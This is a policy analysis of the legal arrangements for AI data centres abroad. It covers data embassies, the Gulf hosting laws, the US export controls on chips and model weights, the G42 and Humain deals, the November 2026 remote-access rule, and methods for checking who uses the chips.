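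The paper also measures how much compute the United States could claim authority over, which is more than it can control under existing law. It suggests that operators could keep records for governments, check developers' promises about how they use compute, and enforce rules. The CLOUD Act governs data disclosure, so a government that wanted Amazon to stop a training run in Norway would need another legal basis. According to the paper, the United States would probably have to negotiate such claims with the host states.

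### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A host state can agree to give up some of its territorial power over a data centre. Estonia runs much of its government on digital records, and after the cyberattacks of 2007 it wanted copies abroad. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement to keep data and systems in Luxembourg. The full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the Luxembourg government's bill asking parliament to approve the agreement. Patrick Houtsch, who directed the Luxembourg government's IT centre, told Euronews (2019) that the immunity was the innovative part and that a public cloud could not have offered Estonia the same guarantees.

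Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in working condition, and Estonia pays a lease cost that the two countries' agencies set separately. Estonia owns the equipment. The premises are inviolable, so no Luxembourg official, police officer or soldier may enter without approval from Estonia's representative, although Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. All data Estonia stores there counts as Estonian state archives, which no court may search or seize. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites. The two states agreed to send disputes to three arbitrators.

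Either Estonia or Luxembourg may end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg can't tell who that is, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. This would matter most if another country occupied Estonia and installed a government that demanded the servers.

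Much of this comes from the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), which makes embassies inviolable, protects their archives "wherever they may be" and guarantees their right to communicate in code. Denza, in *Inviolability of the Archives*, explains that the drafters chose "inviolable" to mean both that the host's authorities must not interfere with the archives and that the host must protect them from others. The Estonian agreement contains both duties.

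But the Convention protects the premises and archives of a diplomatic mission, and storing land registers and pension records is not a mission's function. The two governments therefore wrote in the preamble that the Convention was not sufficient for hosting data. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Convention does not apply to it. The agreement's emergency exception is also new, since the Convention has none for embassies. The agreement differs most from the Convention in its treatment of people. It gives no privileges or immunities to any individual, so an Estonian technician who works in the data centre has no special protection from Luxembourg's courts.

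A data embassy, like an ordinary embassy, remains part of the host state's territory. Luxembourg's law therefore applies inside Estonia's data embassy, but Luxembourg's officials may not enter to enforce it. The agreement between Luxembourg and Estonia binds only those two states, so it would not stop an American court from ordering an American company to disclose Estonian data that the company could access from the United States.

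### Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* extends some of this protection to private companies. It places a foreign customer's content in a Bahraini data centre under the exclusive jurisdiction of the courts and authorities of the customer's home state. "Content" includes software, data and the results of computations, so it almost certainly covers model weights. If a German company stored files there, a German court could order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve them. The provider would have to inform Bahrain's Attorney General, and Bahraini authorities would have to enforce a final order if the German court asked.

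Bahrain's decree only partly resembles a data embassy law, though *Diplomatic immunity for data*, by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, treats it as one. The decree covers the content but does not make the building or the machines inviolable. It applies only to foreign states and data centres that the Council of Ministers has designated. The Council can later exclude them, after which the protection lasts another 120 days, which is plenty of time to send weights home but not to move a large cluster. *Data Interoperability*, a page on the government portal Bahrain.bh, still lists the decree among the current rules.

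Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* compares the three arrangements the draft law would offer. A "private hub", which is close to the Estonian model, would rest on an agreement between two governments. The guest country's law would apply, and the hub would have privileges like those of diplomats. It would host only the guest state's data, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. A company would run an "extended hub" under an agreement with the guest state, whose law would also apply there, but with fewer privileges. In a "virtual hub", which resembles Bahrain's system, a provider approved by the Saudi regulator could place a customer's content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the country where the customer is based.

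The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, even in the virtual hub, Saudi authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or another state. That would give them considerable discretion over the content they would most want to see.

The draft did not seem to have become law by mid-2026, though the evidence comes from two blogs and better evidence is hard to find. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, on the blog of the data centre contractor Introl, reports that consultation closed on 14 May 2025 and that the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. It forecast a final text in early 2026. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reports that the draft was still under review on 9 June 2026.

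### A Saudi court orders access to American weights

*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, October 2026) reported that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned to dedicate 50 megawatts of computing to an unnamed American client from June 2027. The plan was not yet final. Suppose it goes ahead, and the client is a frontier developer that runs its best model there. Someone uses the model to break into a Saudi oil company's control systems. A Saudi judge orders the developer to give investigators a copy of the weights, but American law forbids releasing them to any foreign government.

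That prohibition is hypothetical but plausible. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though the Trump administration dropped it that May.

If the site is an ordinary data centre, the judge has clear territorial jurisdiction, because the attack hit a Saudi company and the machines are in Saudi Arabia. He can fine the developer, freeze its Saudi bank accounts and perhaps jail its local manager. If the developer obeys him, American prosecutors can charge it, and the people responsible for a wilful breach of export law can face up to twenty years in prison. The developer would surely tell the judge that it can't comply without committing a crime at home. American courts have sometimes rejected this argument. In 1984 an appeals court upheld a fine of about $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian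 bank, for its delay in producing records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted their disclosure.

If Humain operates the site, the judge can order its staff to remove the drives without the developer's help. Investigators won't be able to read the weights on those drives if they are encrypted and the keys are in California, although weights in a running machine's memory are harder to protect. The developer could also delete its copy remotely, which would satisfy American law but leave the manager in Riyadh in a considerably worse position.

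If Saudi Arabia and the United States had signed the Estonian agreement word for word, with the United States in Estonia's place, the police could not enter the data centre and the court could not seize anything inside. But the agreement protects only data that the guest state stores on equipment it owns, and here the developer would be storing its weights on Humain's machines. If the American government bought the machines and stored the weights itself, the agreement would cover them, but serving commercial customers from those machines would be hard to reconcile with its purpose of hosting a government's data. A backup copy would easily fit that purpose, but no American developer needs a backup in Saudi Arabia. The agreement also would not protect the manager, because it gives no immunity to people.

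The developer might be better protected in a virtual hub under the Saudi draft. American courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over its weights, so the Saudi judge should refuse the investigators' request and leave them to apply in the United States. But the draft reserves the Saudi authorities' right to take action, and an attack on the oil industry is an obvious case for using it.

The legal protection of model weights on an American military base depends on whose copy they are. Suppose the machines stood on a base in Saudi Arabia under terms like those of the NATO agreement, which lets visiting forces police the premises they occupy. International law also generally forbids a court to seize another state's military property, so a copy that the US Air Force held for its own work would be well protected. The developer's commercial copy would not have immunity merely because it was on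 the base. In practice, the Saudi police would not fight their way in, and the dispute would go to diplomats. A Saudi judge could still act against the developer's staff and property elsewhere in the country, and the Saudi government could reopen the terms of the base.

Special status for a site protects a developer much less if the developer also has an office, bank accounts and engineers in the host state. A developer worried about court orders to release its weights should make sure that nobody in the host state can release them, and should tell the host so in advance, since a judge has less reason to jail a manager who cannot comply.

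### Can a company's weights be protected like state records?

Two states can agree to protect a private company's files, and Bahrain's decree shows that a host can provide much of that protection through ordinary legislation. It's less obvious why a host should want to. The preamble to the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* says that immunities exist to let missions represent their states, not to benefit individuals, and a private developer represents only its shareholders. Many countries no longer give even foreign governments immunity for their commercial dealings, so a cement supplier can sue a foreign ministry in London over an unpaid bill. The developer would therefore be asking for more protection than a state would get in the same business.

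The case for protecting a frontier model's weights is that a leaked copy could be dangerous in the wrong hands and no court can take it back. This is not a reason to exempt the company from the host state's law.

Under an agreement, host authorities could promise not to seize, copy or inspect the weights without the home state's consent. Their courts would still hear claims for damages, and could order the developer to stop serving local customers or to close the site. Investigators would get records of a suspect's exchanges with the model, along with supervised tests of the model. In the oil company case, those records would probably be far more useful to the police than the weights. The home state would have to promise quick help with requests for evidence, because the host would be giving up the power to seize it.

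Such a clause would bind courts and police only as long as the host's government respected it, and it would not stop a host from secretly stealing the weights.

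## How agreements to build AI data centres abroad work

The terms for an AI data centre abroad are spread across a political understanding between governments, the home state's permission to export the chips, and contracts between companies. A military base, by comparison, usually has one main agreement between two governments.

The political understanding gets the most publicity but has the least legal force. Two leaders announce a "framework" or "partnership", and their staff publish a fact sheet with large numbers. If one government later breaks its promise, the other cannot take it to court.

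Export permission is legally binding. The US Commerce Department grants it through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can license particular shipments with conditions or change the regulations so that certain buyers no longer need a licence. BIS publishes its regulations, but US law keeps individual licences confidential unless the government decides that release is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore often know that a shipment had security conditions but not what they were.

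The contracts settle who pays for the site, who builds and operates it, and who rents the machines. They bind the companies, and courts or arbitrators can enforce them, but most stay secret.

These agreements bind the host's government only loosely. If the United Arab Emirates (UAE) failed to make an investment it had promised, the United States could not sue, but it could stop approving chip exports. That is how American officials enforce political promises in practice.

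### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last full week, the Biden administration tried to set export terms for the whole world in a single rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened controls on chips and added one on model weights. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it.

The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Norway, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none. All other countries were in the middle tier, which put Poland, Israel and Switzerland alongside the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A middle-tier country could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027 under ordinary licences.

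A large cloud company could exceed that national limit if it met strict security standards and accepted caps on where it put its machines. An American company that qualified had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter outside the top tier of countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. A company with a million chips of one type could therefore have put at most 70,000 of them in the UAE.

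These caps would have ruled out some later plans. One gigawatt can power roughly 350,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Under the 7% cap, a single company would have needed about five million such chips worldwide to fill a one-gigawatt site in the UAE.

The control on weights applied to closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, but companies from top-tier countries could have kept them in other top-tier countries without one.

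The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its compliance dates. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and removes its control on weights. American export rules therefore no longer contain any control specific to the weights of advanced closed models.

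Exports of advanced chips to the Gulf still required a licence after the Diffusion Rule was dropped. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the Trump administration went back to enforcing earlier rules, which required a licence to export these chips to several groups of countries. The UAE was in one of those groups because of concerns about missile technology.

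### From the Microsoft deal to the November 2025 licences

The central company on the Emirati side is G42, an AI group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Core42 is G42's cloud business. American officials had long worried about G42's dealings with Chinese companies, especially Huawei.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which binds only the two of them, though they worked out its security terms in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft said that it could impose financial penalties for a breach and take G42 to arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. The full text does not appear to be public. The arrangement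 leaves Microsoft to police a company that it partly owns and hopes to do a lot of business with.

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a joint AI campus as part of a wider technology framework. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes two projects that people often confuse. The UAE-US AI Campus is the overall plan for up to five gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

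Approvals under the framework also depended on the UAE reaffirming its commitment to match its own buildout with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring published on Mondaq.

The chips followed slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. That was enough for about 100 megawatts in each country, or a tenth of Stargate UAE. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. It reportedly acted only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

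### What the July 2026 rule says

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) also took the country off two lists, one for concerns about chemical and biological weapons and the other for missile technology.

The rule keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of recipients. Government agencies are exempt, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not. G42 and Core42 are exempt by name, as are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on the list, although it could probably rent machines in the UAE from Amazon or Google. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, still needs licences, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications that involve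 it.

Any other company in the UAE must apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and should consider the applicant's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process undefined and predicts that some private companies will gain little from the rule in the near term.

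The exemptions for the eight American companies have no end date. Those for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule's introduction says that the two will have to apply for fresh approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control experts had never seen such a clause. They did not know whether G42 could satisfy it by incorporating in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake to an American company.

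The clause about becoming American appears only in the introduction. Under the regulation itself, the exemption expires unless BIS acts, with no exception for a company that has moved. If G42 moved its head office to Delaware, it would be wise to get BIS's agreement in writing.

If G42's exemption runs out next April, Stargate UAE might still go ahead. The July rule requires the final recipient of the chips and all their end users to be on the list, but it does not require the purchaser to be. As worded, it would let G42 pay for a shipment that Oracle receives and OpenAI uses, without anyone needing a licence. If G42 took delivery itself, the exporter would need one. The American companies therefore have a considerably more secure position in Abu Dhabi than G42 does.

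The rule doesn't mention the conditions of November 2025. BIS had imposed those conditions through licences, so they no longer apply to new shipments to G42. Just Security argues that G42 is therefore free of the earlier security conditions, and that limits on Chinese companies' remote use of its data centres have also ended. The conditions on chips that G42 already had have probably lapsed too, since American regulations generally release a foreign buyer from licence conditions once it could receive the same goods without a licence. It is unclear whether those conditions would apply again if the exemption ended.

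American bans on certain end uses and end users still apply to everyone on the list, and G42 remains bound by its contracts, including whatever it promised Microsoft. The November 2026 rule also introduced a worldwide control on data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. This closed a gap that Just Security had identified, which had lasted about four months.

### What has been built and delivered

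By July 2026, according to Just Security, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, and nobody had said how many it contained. In late October The National wrote that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due this year, that their progress was unclear, and that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state AI company who said that work had never stopped, and reports that the 200 megawatts were almost finished. The executive had an interest in saying so, but satellite images also suggested that construction had continued through the war.

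After Iran hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and named Stargate as a target, the Emiratis changed the plan for the rest and began replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Each additional site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and a dispersed campus would suit inference better than frontier training.

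The war has also weakened the business case for building data centres in the UAE, just as the country got generous export terms. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months there, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital costs a year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

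### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia started with the same number of approved chips but now has weaker legal protection for its supply. Humain had spoken of 600,000 chips over three years, and it received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. The July rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on licences.

In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, pointed to defence ties to explain why the two countries had diverged. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status it shares only with India. It also hosts an American export control officer, while it isn't clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Links with China do not clearly distinguish the two countries, since Huawei has sold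 cloud services in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

For an American developer, the difference may be smaller than it looks. The client planning to use 50 megawatts of Humain's computing would want to know whether Humain's licence covers its work and what happens to the machines if the US government revokes that licence. A developer renting from G42 should ask much the same questions about April 2027.

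### Microsoft in Norway

The arrangements can be far simpler in an allied democracy. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent AI computing near Narvik, in northern Norway, from a joint venture of the Norwegian industrial company Aker and the British company Nscale. The contract was worth about $6.2 billion over roughly five years. At the time, BIS was not enforcing its worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips in Norway. The November 2026 rule removed that requirement, although controls on Chinese buyers and users still apply there. Norway also did not have to promise matching investments in America.

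Only the contract and ordinary Norwegian law therefore apply. Norway can control the site through planning, the power grid and the rules that apply to every data centre operator. Microsoft has no special immunity there, and no public agreement commits the US government to anything. The US government seems content with this because it already trusts Norway to keep the chips out of Chinese hands. It did not have that trust in the UAE, so it wrote detailed conditions for the agreement there.

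### Two readings of the July rule

Supporters see the July rule as sensible treatment of a partner. BIS cites decades of joint work against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign that began in February, and Emirati investments in the United States. The Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Supporters can also argue that the Gulf will buy the technology from someone, and that an Emirati AI industry that relies on American chips, software and shareholders has strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

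Just Security instead calls the rule a surrender of "control over compute", one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets. It finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return. The main reported promise is that G42 will become mostly American-owned. On this view, the United States could have demanded audits, limits on customers and protection for weights in exchange for each batch of chips, and has now given up that chance.

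Critics also suspect a corrupt motive. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, for $500 million, and Just Security names Sheikh Tahnoon as the buyer. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, adds that MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. The payments do not prove that anyone bought an export rule, since the war and the investment pledges could also explain it, but they make the rule politically fragile. Democratic lawmakers had promised to investigate if they won Congress, and the new Congress will convene about three months before G42's exemption expires.

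The surrender reading goes too far on the supply of chips. Just Security writes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of them, but does not mention that the rule expires in April 2027 or that its text lets BIS give notice at any time. The United States still has considerable leverage over the supply of the next generation of chips. The reading is much more persuasive on supervision. A licence with conditions lets the home state require reports on how a buyer uses each shipment, and the July rule replaced that with approval of the buyer. American officials could still threaten not to renew the rule to influence G42's conduct before April, but that is a blunt way to obtain a specific security improvement, such as a better lock on the server room.

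### The agreements compared

Basing terms vary widely, so the table gives typical ones. It uses Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg for the data embassy and the UAE for the AI data centre deal.

| | Basing agreement | Data embassy | AI data centre deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two governments | Two governments | Companies, under a framework between two governments |
| Legal form | Treaty or executive agreement, sometimes with secret terms | Published international agreement | Political framework, US regulations and licences, private contracts |
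| Entry | Depends on the agreement; visiting forces often control access | Host officials need the guest state's approval, except in an emergency | Host officials may enter under local law |
| Applicable law | Host law, with criminal jurisdiction over visiting forces shared | Host law, but host officials may not enforce it inside | Host law, plus US export law and US law on American companies |
| Uses needing host consent | Often combat missions; sometimes new kinds of weapon | Hosting the guest state's data, agreed in advance | No published list; local law applies, and the US restricts some uses |
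| Defence | Visiting forces guard the site, usually with the host's help | Host must protect it as well as its own sites | Company guards, and the host's police and armed forces |
| Term | From a renewable few years to 99 years | Until one side ends it with 24 months' notice | Set by contract; G42's chip exemption ends on 6 April 2027 |
| Exit and removal of assets | Visiting forces usually take their equipment and leave the buildings | Host hands data and equipment only to the guest state's representative | Owner keeps the chips, but moving them abroad may need US permission |

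The basing analogy fails most clearly over permission. The United States needed Spain's permission to use Rota against Iran, whereas in Abu Dhabi the host needs American permission, first to obtain the chips and then for some ways of using them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, even chips already installed abroad can need new American authorisation if the data centre starts selling enough of their computing to Chinese companies. No basing agreement gives the visiting state comparable power over the host's own property. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule seems to expand BIS's legal authority, because the agency used to say that selling computing capacity was not an export.

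Data centres also differ from military bases in who owns the equipment. When the American navy left Subic Bay, it took its ships. G42 owns its chips, so if relations collapsed, the United States could refuse to sell it more but could not take back the ones it already had. Amazon owns its machines in the UAE and could in principle remove them, though not quickly or in the middle of a war. A foreign base also houses the home state's forces, so anyone who attacks it attacks that state directly. A company's data centre gives the host less assurance that anyone will come to help.

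Both governments must agree to change a basing agreement, whereas BIS can rewrite an export rule alone. It issued the July rule without first asking for public comment. In November it imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Singapore has given the American navy access to its facilities since 1990 under an agreement that both governments have renewed. Its data centre companies had no comparable agreement for chips, and their terms changed within days of the November rule's release.

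## Access: who may enter, use and rent a hosted facility

People use the word "access" for four different rights over a hosted data centre: the right of host officials to enter the building, the right of the home state to use the machines in a crisis, the right of the host's ministries and companies to part of the compute, and the right of customers in other countries to rent the machines over the internet.

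An agreement can grant any one of the rights to enter, use or rent a facility and refuse the others. Estonia can use its servers in Luxembourg whenever it likes, including during an invasion, but Luxembourg's officials normally can't enter, and Luxembourg has no claim on the machines. At a commercial data centre in Malaysia, by contrast, Malaysian inspectors can enter and most of the customers may be foreign, but no government has a right to any of the capacity.

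### Entry and crisis use

Fire inspectors, labour inspectors and police can enter an ordinary commercial data centre, sometimes with a court order. An inspector in a server hall can count the machines and check their serial numbers, which helps to show whether imported chips are still there. The inspector can't see who is using a chip or for what, because that information is in the operator's systems. A host that mainly cares about how the chips are used should ask for records. It could then accept escorted visits at agreed times, which would worry the operator much less.

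The home state has weaker rights of access to a hosted data centre than to a military base. The US government has no general right to use an American company's data centre abroad, so in a crisis it would first have to seek access as a customer. The Pentagon could, for example, rent more computing in Frankfurt from Amazon, which could displace other customers if their contracts allowed it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require American companies to put defence orders first, but it is uncertain how far this power extends to machines that a foreign subsidiary owns in Germany.

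The host and a foreign government may need the same machines at the same time. If Iran attacked the UAE again, the American and Emirati armed forces might both ask Microsoft for its spare capacity in Abu Dhabi. A government that wants guaranteed computing capacity in a crisis should therefore reserve it beforehand. A host worried about being drawn into someone else's war should ask for notice of military work at the facility, or a right to refuse it, because it is unlikely to find out about the work otherwise.

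### The host's share of the compute

The best-known figure for the UAE comes from a preliminary agreement, which Reuters reported in May 2025, to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, matching the 100,000 a year it had sought, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. But the July 2026 rule sets no quotas, and the only approval for G42 with a known number was for up to 35,000 chips, in November 2025.

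Even less information is available about Saudi Arabia, where no division between Saudi and American users has been made public. Humain and xAI announced plans in November 2025 for a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom, and Humain's 50-megawatt plan is also for an American client. If these go ahead, much of the computing in Saudi-owned buildings will be for American clients.

Dividing chips by recipient does not reliably show who uses them. If G42 takes delivery of 35,000 chips and rents them to OpenAI, the chips are Emirati by recipient but American by user. The reverse is true if Microsoft rents chips to an Emirati ministry.

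Local companies outside the approved groups can still apply for licences. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), American officials will presume approval of applications for the UAE and for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia. This helps local companies, but a licence only permits them to buy chips and doesn't guarantee them any particular number.

A host that negotiates a share of a facility should also specify what the share covers. A fifth of a 100-megawatt site could mean 20 megawatts of chips that the host owns, a fifth of the computing hours over a year, or an option to rent a fifth of the site at the market price. If the share is in hours, the operator could supply them mostly at night, but a hospital needs capacity during the day. A university training a model needs many connected chips for weeks at a time. None of these arrangements entitles the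 host to a particular company's model.

### Renting a chip that you may not buy

Suppose that in early 2026 a Shanghai AI company wanted 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nvidia could not sell them to it without an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) later confirmed that this rule also applied if the company bought through a subsidiary in Singapore.

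The company could instead rent chips from a Malaysian data centre operator with no Chinese owners. The operator buys the chips, which at the time needed no licence to enter Malaysia, and installs them in Johor, near Singapore. The Shanghai company receives login details, sends its code and training data to Johor over the internet, and trains the model on the chips there. A few weeks later it downloads the finished weights and ends the rental, without any of the chips having entered China.

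This worked because BIS did not then count the sale of computing capacity as an export. An October 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China but, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), did not expressly address whether that included renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips.

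BIS now says that some of this renting was illegal all along. According to Holland & Knight, the agency reads the 2023 rule as covering any data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the compute. On that reading, the Shanghai company's rental was lawful if its 2,000 chips made up a third of the Johor site's compute, but the chips needed a licence if they made up all of it. BIS advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. This is rather hard on operators, since the May guidance stated that it did not require legitimate data centres to stop using their chips.

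### The November 2026 requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force since 19 November, introduced a control aimed at the renting of computing power. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia and Nicaragua.

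The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster between buildings.

The control also covers indirect customers, so it applies if a Japanese company rents chips in Johor to train a model for a Chinese company. An operator who starts serving restricted companies after the chips arrive also needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale notes that American operators abroad have no exemption.

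Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. No licence is needed for computing that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software.

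The Shanghai company could still rent 333 B200s in Johor without a licence, as long as no other restricted company was renting there and its share stayed below half of the site. Those chips are enough to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but they are a small fraction of the 100,000 at Abilene. The company could rent similar numbers of chips from other operators, although connecting their sites for one training run might make them count as a single data centre.

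A Chinese developer could also rent computing power in Virginia. The National Law Review points out that the export control does not cover computing rented from a facility in the United States, because those chips were never exported. American investigators can question an operator in Virginia far more easily than one in Malaysia, which may be a reason to treat the two differently, but the exemption still undercuts the rule's aim of keeping Chinese developers away from American chips.

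The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that the US Commerce Department will watch for host governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or stricter export controls. Malaysia therefore has a reason to police rentals in Johor even if its own law permits them.

The rule's legal basis may be its weakest part. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the bill would expressly extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of advanced computing. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. WilmerHale reported that the bill had not become law as of 18 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

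BIS has a good argument for attaching conditions to new chip shipments, which export law has always allowed. It has a harder time justifying control over a Malaysian company that rents out chips it has owned for two years. The rule's limits on new deliveries might therefore survive even if its limits on existing rentals do not. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so the terms could change without a court case.

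### Checking who is using the chips

The November rule relies mainly on customer identification. A chip seller must obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. This gives the US government information about a foreign site that its officials have no right to enter. A January 2026 rule on sales of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) likewise requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

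These checks show which company signed the contract and who owns it on paper, but not what the customer runs. A Shanghai developer could pay a businessman in Jakarta to set up a company, rent the chips and pass on the login details. An honest operator in Johor might see nothing wrong with the documents.

Operator records can reveal more because they show which account used which chips and for how long. An inspector can use them to work out whether restricted customers exceeded the limit. Steady use of 2,000 chips for six weeks would also look odd for a Jakarta company with three employees. But the records don't identify the person behind an account, and the operator, who earns money from the rental, can alter them.

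Electricity and import records are harder to fake together than separately. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. A site with 2,000 B200s should draw nearly six megawatts at full load. If it never draws more than one megawatt, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. If it draws six, the chips are probably there, but the power data don't show who is using them.

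Location checks on chips deal with the same problem of missing hardware. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in fibre have a maximum speed, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy, and someone who extracted the key could answer from a different device. The method also can't distinguish Johor from Singapore, which are about 20 kilometres apart.

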